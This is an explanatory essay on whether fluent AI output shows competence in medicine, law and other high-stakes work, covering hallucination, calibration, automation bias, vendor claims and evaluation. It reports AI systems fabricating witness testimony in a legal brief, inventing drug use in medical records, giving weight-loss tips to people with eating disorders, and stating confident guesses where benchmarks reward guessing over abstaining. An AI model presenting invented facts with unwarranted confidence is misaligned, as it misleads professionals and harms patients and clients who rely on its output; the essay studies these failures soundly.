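# Does fluent AI output show competence? Vendor claims and independent evaluation in high-stakes work

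## Fluency, competence and what buyers of AI tools are told

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request. Doctors use such programs to draft notes and letters, lawyers use them to summarise records and prepare briefs, and officials and managers use them to write reports that they then base decisions on. The programs almost always write well, but they are correct less often, by a margin that depends on the task, and the wording of a wrong answer often gives no sign of the error. In high-stakes decisions, errors can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, money or rights and are hard to reverse. Organisations that want to use the programs for such decisions need to know how much they can infer from a fluent, confident answer, and who should test a product before anyone relies on it.

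In one severe case, Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, New Mexico, was appealing the murder conviction of a man serving a life sentence. He gave OpenAI's ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case papers, and presumed that it would return "a bulletproof summary", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) recounts from the court's order that the brief he filed contained testimony from four witnesses who do not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's decisions. Aarons admitted that he had verified neither the facts nor the law before signing, and called it an honest mistake. The court held him in contempt,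 fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board.

One of the invented passages described the shooter as wearing dark pants and a white shirt. Real testimony contains the same kind of detail, so only someone who had attended the trial or checked the transcript would know the passage was invented. The case can't show how often this happens, because ChatGPT may have summarised many other transcripts faithfully that month without any news coverage.

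### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | request, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

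No factor in that product represents whether the reply is true. Truth affects the reply indirectly, through the training that set the probabilities. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) outline the stages of this training in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of web pages, reference works and computer code. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train it on curated examples of instructions and good responses, and sometimes on people's judgments of which replies are better.

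This partly explains why wrong answers can read as well as right ones. The grammar of English, the layout of a legal brief and the tone of a consultant's letter recur across millions of documents, so a model trains on many examples of them. What one witness said about a shirt appears in one transcript. If the model misses that detail, it can still complete the sentence with "white", which reads well even if it is wrong. Some researchers add that training and scoring reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Many current products let the model write out intermediate reasoning, search the web or run code before it replies. These steps catch many errors, but the model still composes the final answer token by token.

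Retrieval-augmented generation is the most common attempt to tie a model's answers to evidence. The system searches a collection of documents, such as case law or a hospital's guidelines, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the user's question. This supplies facts that the model's training lacked and gives the reader something to check the answer against. Errors can still enter at either step. The search can fetch the wrong passage. Such systems commonly rank passages by similarity of meaning, and Taillandier and colleagues point out that similarity does not track the order of events or what caused what. An overruled judgment may resemble a lawyer's question more closely than the judgment that overruled it. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can misstate it. Aarons had supplied the transcript himself, with no search involved, and the output still included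 witnesses who were not in it.

### Six terms

The same few words recur throughout the debate, and people use several of them loosely.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | How smooth, well-formed and assured a text reads, whether or not it is true | A discharge letter in perfect prose that names the wrong drug |
| Competence | How reliably a system gets a defined task right under the conditions in which people will use it | A dictation tool that records the right dose in 995 of 1,000 consultations on a noisy ward |
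| Hallucination | Output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact | The police officers who never testified in New Mexico |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated or perceived confidence and the actual rate of being right | Of the answers that a system marks "90% sure", nine in ten are right |
| Discrimination | The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones | A pharmacist who picks out the three wrong doses in a list of fifty |
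| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence | A nurse who enters the dose on the screen although the paper chart shows another |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. A system that labels every answer "80% sure" and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, because the label doesn't help users identify which answers are wrong.

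Taillandier and colleagues treat persuasive prose as a problem of judges failing to tell valid outputs from invalid ones, and propose a way to measure it. People rate how plausible each output seems, and researchers separately establish which outputs are valid. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen valid output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one. Their index of the "Fluency Fallacy" is 1 − AUC. A score of 0 means that plausibility ratings separate valid from invalid outputs perfectly, 0.5 means that they do no better than chance, and anything above 0.5 means that invalid outputs tend to seem more plausible than valid ones. They devised the index for simulated social agents and report no measurements with it, but its definition is not specific to that field.

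Automation bias is a tendency, and researchers call the resulting act "overreliance." *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one shouldn't. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which people ignore a system that is right and lose the benefit.

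### Why fluent text persuades

Psychologists began to study the link between ease and belief well before language models existed. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues had people rate the truth of forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and in a later session rate forty more, half of which they had already heard. People rated the repeated statements as more probably true than the new ones. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, review this research and trace much of the effect to processing fluency, the felt ease with which a person takes something in. (Fluency in the table above is a property of the text. Processing fluency is an experience in the reader, which fluent text tends to produce.)

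If repeated statements seem truer because they are easier to process, then anything else that makes a statement easier to read should also make it seem truer. Reber and Schwarz tested this in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", some in colours that stood out sharply from a white screen and some in paler ones. The students called the sharply visible statements true more often. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, compared with roughly half a standard deviation for repetition in the 70 studies that Dechêne and colleagues pooled in 2010. Other researchers found that rhyming aphorisms such as "Birds of a feather flock together" seem truer than non-rhyming versions such as "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz,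 Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists readable handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent among the other things that make information easier to process.

The findings on coloured place names are hard to extend directly to a lawyer reading a brief. The participants had little else to judge by, and a colour effect of that size would not lead an attentive reader to accept an invented policeman. But a language model's text is easy to read for several reasons at once, including coherent structure, regular spelling and familiar phrasing, and Reber and Unkelbach note that people seem unable to distinguish ease from one source from ease from another.

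They also defend the habit. By Bayes' theorem,

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) P(true) / [P(fluent | true) P(true) + P(fluent | false) P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. The probability that a fluent statement is true, P(true | fluent), then equals P(true), the share of true statements among those a person has met. As long as that share is above one half, judging by ease beats guessing. In their illustration, 90% of the fluent statements are true and people accept 60% of them, so people are right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. People can also learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, as Unkelbach's participants did in 2007 after training on statements where the easy-to-read ones were always false.

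The formula shows what changes when the author is a machine. Among human authors, polish is some evidence of competence, because a person who can write a coherent cardiology report has usually studied cardiology. If sound reports are fluent four times as often as unsound ones, a reader who starts at even odds and sees a fluent report should put the probability that it is sound at 80%. But if a model writes its right and wrong answers equally well, the ratio is one, and the reader's estimate should stay at the system's rate of being right on this kind of task. That rate is the system's competence, and the reader can't learn it by reading more of the system's prose.

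Confidence works in a similar way. Thomas and McFadyen proposed the "confidence heuristic", in which people express confidence in proportion to what they know and listeners defer to the more confident speaker. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested both halves in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One partner held a police-style composite picture that resembled the target, and the other held one that did not closely resemble anyone. In a pilot, people chose the target 73% of the time with good composites and 7% with poor ones. The partners could talk but not show each other the pictures, and their pay depended on both partners' choices. The results confirmed the heuristic. A later experiment found similar effects over instant messaging, so tone of voice and facial expression are apparently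 not essential.

According to Pulford and colleagues, the heuristic works only if the speaker's confidence matches the speaker's knowledge and both parties want the same outcome. Their counterexample is a used-car dealer who assures a customer that a car is good for five more years. People can choose badly even when the adviser has no conflicting interest. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments, and in two of them the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

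Evidence of error changes this. Tenney and colleagues showed in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that a mistake damages a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's, and may leave the hesitant witness more credible. Adults make this correction but children of five and six do not, according to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*. Adults can therefore correct their habit of believing assured speakers, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

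Ibrahim and colleagues write that current language models default to confident, fluent output and cannot reliably express uncertainty, so their confidence is no longer a reliable sign of knowledge. A user who does not check the output never sees the mistakes that would lower her trust. Separate experiments have tested how far fluent errors mislead trained professionals.

### From developer to user

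Several organisations usually stand between a model and the patient or client. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the model. A vendor adds instructions, a document collection and an interface, and sells the result as a product, such as an AI scribe that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note. A hospital buys the scribe and a doctor uses it. Sometimes fewer organisations are involved. Aarons got his tool straight from the developer, so he was the buyer, the user and the only person who could check its output.

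The developer knows how the model alone scores on public benchmarks and internal tests. It generally does not know which documents a vendor will feed the model, or what a particular clinic's abbreviations mean. The vendor is better placed to assess the finished product because it can run it on test cases and have experts mark the output. Some vendors' staff publish such work. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), for example, covers errors in medical summaries and comes from Tortus AI, a London company that sells software of this kind. But the vendor chooses the cases, defines what counts as an error and decides whether to share the results. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the vendor's earlier results apply only to the old version of the product.

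Buyers usually start from a vendor claim, which is the seller's public or contractual statement about what the product can do or how often it errs. To check that claim, a buyer needs either an independent evaluation, designed, run and reported by someone who does not profit from the sale, or a local validation, which tests the product on the buyer's own cases with its own staff. Either result means little without a baseline, usually the error rate of professionals working unaided.

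Each user sees only a small share of an AI tool's output. Suppose that an AI scribe makes one serious error in every 200 notes, and that a doctor signs 20 notes a day. If she catches half of the serious errors, she will find about one a month and may reasonably conclude that the tool is excellent. A hospital with 300 such doctors would file 15 uncaught errors a day. The vendor would hear only about errors that someone caught and reported, so a short list of complaints could reflect either a good product or poor checking.

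Healthwatch England, the national patient watchdog, found that AI scribes in the National Health Service (NHS) were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, and none of the 27 products in use is regulated as a medical device (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who had consented to AI transcription and then found invented drug use in her medical letter. She had no part in choosing the product but caught the error herself.

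These failings occur in capable systems. The strongest models of December 2026 write working software and carry out long tasks with little help. The evaluation group METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would take, and has found that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate is growing rapidly. But most of METR's tasks involve software, which anyone can test by running it, and there is no comparable test for a discharge letter.

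People who agree on all of this still disagree about what a buyer should do. Some say that a fluent answer proves nothing, and that an organisation should not trust a product until someone independent has tested it on the task it will be used for. Others say that the systems have already shown their ability and that every month of delay harms patients and clients. A third group would start using the tools now, because they think it is safe enough if a doctor or lawyer checks each output.

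## The view that a fluent answer proves nothing until the system is tested

People who want testing first argue that a product's fluent prose gives a buyer almost no reason to believe any one answer until someone has measured how often the product gets that particular task right. They need not think the systems are bad. No single author sets out the whole case, but computer scientists, philosophers, economists and lawyers have each made parts of it, which together give four premises.

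1. Developers train models to write plausible text, and the tests by which they compare models usually reward a guess over "I don't know".
2. Wrong answers therefore read about as well as right ones, and fluency hardly separates them.
3. The vendor knows where the product fails, and the buyer does not.
4. A model can do one task well and fail at a very similar one, so approval has to attach to a specific use.

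The conclusion is that an organisation should rely on a product only for uses on which someone independent has tested it.

### Why training produces confident guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument about training. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, so this part of the case against trusting fluent output comes largely from a company that sells language models.

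They begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model is fitted to a huge body of text. They compare writing text with a yes-or-no test that they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the statements in the test are valid, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take it: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

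err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_IIV is its error rate on the yes-or-no test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. So a model that can't separate valid statements from errors will also produce errors, even if its training text contained none.

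If someone's birthday never appeared in the training data, a model has no pattern to link the name to the date. It therefore does no better than chance on the yes-or-no test, and err_IIV is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny and the formula puts the error rate close to 100%. Spelling is easier because the same patterns recur everywhere. To estimate how many facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

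A model can avoid all of these errors by declining to answer. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute this kind of guessing to the way benchmarks are scored. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

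OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plainer account of the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to show what this kind of marking hides.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but if a point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the other model −4. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. An answer with probability p of being correct then raises the expected score only if p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

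The pretraining result is a proof under stated assumptions. The explanation of why guessing survives later training is an argument about incentives, so it is less firmly established. The remedy is also partly in use. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an outside test of factual recall from October 2026, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it failed to get right, so it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Developers can evidently train a leading model to decline to answer instead of guessing. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would still choose Claude Fable 5.1, which made over four times as many errors as Gemini 4 Carbon.

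Much professional work also falls outside the birthday argument. Scribes and summarising tools make errors about facts in the material they are given, as ChatGPT did with the New Mexico transcript, and rarity in the training text doesn't explain those errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors of this type to a poor model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning, correctly counted one. Better models may remove many such errors, so the paper doesn't prove that summaries will always contain inventions. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They also warn that search doesn't solve the problem, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

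### How little a fluent answer adds

The premise about fluency is easiest to judge with numbers, which here are illustrative and not measurements of any product. Suppose that a system gets 80% of answers right on some task, and that its prose is fluent in 99% of the right answers and 97% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(right | fluent) = (0.99 × 0.80) / (0.99 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.20) = 0.792 / 0.986 ≈ 80.3%

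The reader should have put the answer's chance of being right at 80% before reading it, and the good prose should raise that estimate by a third of a percentage point.

A hypothetical human junior is also right 80% of the time, but writes fluently in 80% of right answers and only 40% of wrong ones, since people tend to write badly about things they don't understand.

P(right | fluent) = (0.80 × 0.80) / (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.64 / 0.72 ≈ 88.9%

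With these numbers, a clumsy answer is a bad sign whether the system or the junior wrote it, because it is right 57.1% of the time in both cases. But the junior writes clumsily in 28% of answers and the system in 1.4%, so the junior's supervisor gets a warning twenty times as often. Taillandier and colleagues proposed a Fluency Fallacy index, on which 0.5 means that readers do no better than chance. Judging by fluency alone would score 0.49 for the system and 0.30 for the junior.

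The exact percentages don't matter much. For a fluent answer to deserve 90% confidence, right answers would have to be fluent 2.25 times as often as wrong ones, which is hard to believe of any current model. This calculation doesn't show that the system is bad. If it were right 99.9% of the time on the task, its fluent answers would deserve 99.9% confidence. The reader needs to know how often the system is right, and people who trust the systems think they can learn this from other evidence, such as exam results or pretraining loss (how well a model predicts text it has not seen).

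In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus discusses five methods people use to judge websites and strangers, of which style is only one. Chatbots can copy a style without the knowledge behind it. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't earn a reputation either, because it produces sentences without any concern for their truth. Plausibility still helps a reader reject absurd claims, but it gives little reason to accept sensible-sounding ones, since a chatbot does not mark which of its statements are conjecture.

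The fourth method is to check a source on topics the reader already knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, though it has nothing to do with stated confidence. It works on people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. Magnus tried it on ChatGPT with the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers use. When first asked about the thesis, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When first asked about a related and much-discussed argument, it answered fairly well, but then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. One version credited the thesis to James, Popper and Lewis. A reader who had tested the chatbot on the familiar argument would have trusted what it said about the thesis. Buyers use the same method, and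 face the same problem, when their staff try out a tool by asking it a few questions from their own field.

The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus goes too far in saying that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the reader little better off, because disagreement is good evidence of a guess. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, and anyone who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is true, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about an invented folder of financial documents. When the folder included irrelevant files, the models' successes and failures correlated at 0.43 on average, or 0.21 under more lenient marking. Some correlation is expected, since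 human analysts would also struggle with the harder questions.

Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and many current products search databases and link to what they find. Readers can check those links, but style is still not a sign of knowledge, and the premise depends on that part of the argument.

Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom* applies the same idea to organisations. The essay argues that an untested chatbot looks exactly like a tested one, just as a cardboard cockpit can have every dial in place. Its main example is Tessa, a chatbot that replaced the human helpline staff at the US National Eating Disorders Association in 2023. Within days Tessa was giving weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders, and the association shut it down. The essay adds that a chatbot that works well creates a different danger, because more people come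 to rely on it in untested situations.

The Tessa case shows that the same product can produce both reassuring prose and harmful advice. The essay doesn't describe what testing Tessa had undergone, so the case is weaker evidence that a test would have caught the problem. A test that used only polite, clearly worded questions might have missed it. The essay recommends simulating a distressed user who describes symptoms ambiguously.

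### Whether a model can tell its reader when it is unsure

One objection to this view is that a model can also state its confidence in an answer. If those statements were accurate, a doctor could act on the confident answers and check the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models at the time could not reliably express uncertainty, but results from 2026 are more mixed.

The best models did well in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Some questions had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who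 guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing at 25% confidence, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 despite being newer than several models that beat it. One volunteer with a minute per question is a weak human baseline, but the spread between models is large.

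Three other sources from late 2026 let readers directly compare stated confidence with results. Sánchez asked the models in the financial test to rate each answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, state its chances, and then try to settle them. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a model trained from the start to give well-calibrated probabilities.

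| Model and task | Average confidence | Actually right or solved | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol, financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5, the same documents | 91.8% | 89.4% | Sánchez |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, 87 open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| GLiDE V1.2, a mixed set of questions | 82.6% | 81.5% | *GLiDE* |

The two rows from Sánchez cover the easier condition, in which the folder held only relevant documents. GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, so there were no low scores to warn a reader of errors. Fable 5's ratings were more useful: its answers rated 90 or above were right 95% of the time, and those rated in the eighties were right 65% of the time. These figures need some caution because Sánchez works for a company, the test is small, and an audit found that the grading had marked some correct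 answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" in place of "$8.4 million". The models are probably less overconfident than the table suggests, though confident errors persisted under every marking scheme Sánchez tried.

The conjecture results show why calibration and discrimination need to be measured separately. The model's probabilities were far too high, but they ranked the problems sensibly. A solved problem had a 71% chance of having received a higher estimate than an unsolved one. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the estimates to decide where to begin, but would have been badly misled by taking them at face value. The ranking result is rough because it rests on only nine successes. The model also chose its own problems, which probably made it look more overconfident because the selection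 favours problems it had overrated. Still, it solved nine research conjectures, so a badly calibrated system can be very able.

*GLiDE* reports the kind of confidence scores a buyer would want. The model gave 56% of its answers with a confidence above 0.9, and 97.4% of those were right. The rest were right only about 61% of the time, so a professional would know which answers to check most carefully. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.8 percentage points on language tasks and 7.5 on knowledge questions, so even this model's scores are more reliable on some tasks than on others. The scores are also probabilities taken directly from the model's output layer, unlike a chatbot's statement that it is "95% sure", which is generated text.

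Chatbots may be overconfident partly because of the training that makes them helpful. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after they were tuned to follow instructions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The researchers then showed the tuned models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion from the user. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked. A user can therefore get a lower confidence estimate by pasting an answer back as if it were her own and asking how likely it is to be right. The six models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and small models seem especially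 poor at judging their own accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tuned models of three to nine billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

So the reply refutes the claim that nothing in a model's output can help a reader, but it doesn't remove the need for a test. In Sánchez's results, answers with a confidence of 90 or more were right 95% of the time for one model and 83% of the time for another, though users of both would have seen the same sort of number.

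### What the vendor knows and the buyer does not

The premise about vendors is based on George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. Akerlof described a used-car market in which each seller knows the quality of the car and buyers know only the average quality. Buyers will pay no more than an average car is worth to them. Owners of the best cars then withdraw, the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

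In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners whose cars have x below p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which buyers value at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. This is less than p at any price, so nobody buys a car.

Software doesn't fit this exactly. A vendor with an excellent scribe has no reason to withdraw it, because another copy costs almost nothing. The harm is more likely to come from how vendors spend their money. If one company pays for work that halves its serious errors and another pays for a nicer interface, and hospitals can see only the interface, the careful company can't charge enough to recover what it spent. Fluency makes this worse because even the weaker product writes good letters.

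There is some evidence that sellers leave out information buyers need. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration, though OpenAI had reported it for GPT-4. The review is an illustration rather than a full survey. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the omission more to convention than to concealment, since the calculation needs only a confidence score and a grade for each answer. Sellers do sometimes publish unfavorable results, as OpenAI did with the 75% error rate of its o4-mini.

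The premise's weak point is its assumption that the vendor knows how well the system works. A used-car seller has driven the car, but a company that sells a scribe has not heard the consultations in a particular clinic. If neither the vendor nor the buyer knows how well the scribe works there, nobody is hiding anything, and someone has to test it because more openness from the vendor won't produce the missing figure.

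Akerlof also listed remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. The large developers have reputations to lose, and outside testers such as Artificial Analysis publish comparisons that any buyer can read. These safeguards help more with the underlying models than with the products vendors build on them, and reputation works only if customers notice the failures.

### Approving a use and not a model

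There is strong evidence that AI's ability varies across tasks. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped management consultants on many tasks. On one complex task, however, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those without it. In Sánchez's test, all six models answered every question that took two linked look-ups when the folder held only relevant documents. On questions that took five, they got between 55% and 86% right. How hard a question is for people is also a poor guide to how well a model will answer it. In a separate chart-reading quiz, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.6% of the one-step questions right and 92.6% of the two-step ones. Artificial Analysis advises choosing a model by use case where knowledge matters.

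Konrad and colleagues build a licensing scheme on this view. A surgeon gets permission to practise by showing competence in a defined role, and keeps it under monitoring, liability and the threat of losing it. They propose the same for AI, with each permission covering one deployment by one named organisation. They argue mainly against people who would keep AI out of sensitive work until someone can explain what happens inside the model, and reply that societies have never required such an explanation for surgeons. They list six conditions that must be in place and rate how far existing rules in several fields meet them.

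| Condition | What it asks | Medicine (US) | Criminal justice (US) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the approved task? | High | Medium |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | High | Low |
| Monitoring | Would anyone detect failures after release? | Low | Low |
| Accountability | Is a named party responsible? | High | High |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Medium | Low |
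| Revocation | Are there set triggers for withdrawing the system? | Medium | Low |

If any one condition is missing, the deployment doesn't go ahead, however well the system scores on the others. Medicine gets a low mark for monitoring because a 2024 review found a prospective plan for surveillance after release in only 62 of 692 approved AI devices.

Konrad and colleagues consider the objection that general-purpose models have no single use to license. They reply that broad training doesn't justify permission for every use, and that the duty falls on whoever builds the model into a consequential workflow. Where no one can check the outputs, they would forbid the system to act alone but still let it support a named, accountable human. This concedes a lot to people who think review by a professional is a sufficient safeguard. They also reject the claim that an internal audit would be enough,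 citing New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires a bias audit but gives rejected applicants no meaningful way to appeal.

The scheme is a proposal, and the ratings are the authors' own judgments. It is also very strict. Each of the five fields they rate has at least one "low". If a low rating counts as a missing condition, the rule would block high-stakes AI in all five, including tools that make fewer mistakes than the people now doing the work. The scheme does not weigh the lack of an appeal procedure against the errors the tool would prevent.

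Uneven ability is also a problem for people who use it to argue for testing. If a model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one, a test on last year's discharge letters may not cover this year's, and approval for "discharge letters" may be too broad if the tool handles adults well and children badly. Testing works only if ability is steady enough for results on a sample to apply to new cases. Anyone who wants approval by use therefore has to hold that models are uneven between uses but fairly steady within each one, and has to define each use so that this is true.

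Three of the four premises (poor incentives in training, uninformative prose and uneven ability) are reasons to measure a product on the task at hand. A careful test run by the vendor on the hospital's own letters would address them. Only the lemons argument is a reason for someone other than the seller to run the test. It is strongest where a buyer can't see the test cases or repeat the marking.

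None of the premises accounts for what is lost by waiting, either. The Stanford essay concedes that slower deployment delays real benefits, particularly for people whom existing services reach poorly, but calls the alternative indefensible without comparing the two. The comparison may be easy for a helpline that already has trained staff, but a clinic whose patients wait months for a letter has more to lose from a long evaluation, and the argument from fluency doesn't establish how long the clinic should wait.

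## The view that the systems have shown their ability and delay is costly

A clinic that spends a year evaluating a tool treats its patients without it for that year. People who favour quick adoption think this delay does more harm than evaluators admit. They say the leading models have already done well on many tests and their scores are still rising fast. They argue that a buyer should compare a tool with the busy, fallible person who does the work now. If the tool would improve that person's work, withholding it harms patients or clients, even though no one will report that harm as an incident. In their view, an organisation will also learn more from a few months of supervised use than from a long review, because only use shows how its own staff behave with the tool.

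Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) come close to stating the whole view in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, where they write that the most critical bottleneck in medical AI is "no longer better models" but the gap between what models can do and what clinics do with them. Someone who holds this view can accept that a fluent answer alone proves nothing, and rely on measurements instead.

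### How fast measured ability has risen

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. To estimate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise and ran models on the same tasks. A model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly along the curve

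P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Even people who follow these figures closely have guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a middle forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. She withdrew it seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from the January record of about five. She reports an uncertainty range of 5.3 to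 66 hours for the new estimate.

The pace of improvement is better established than the level of ability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human task-completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

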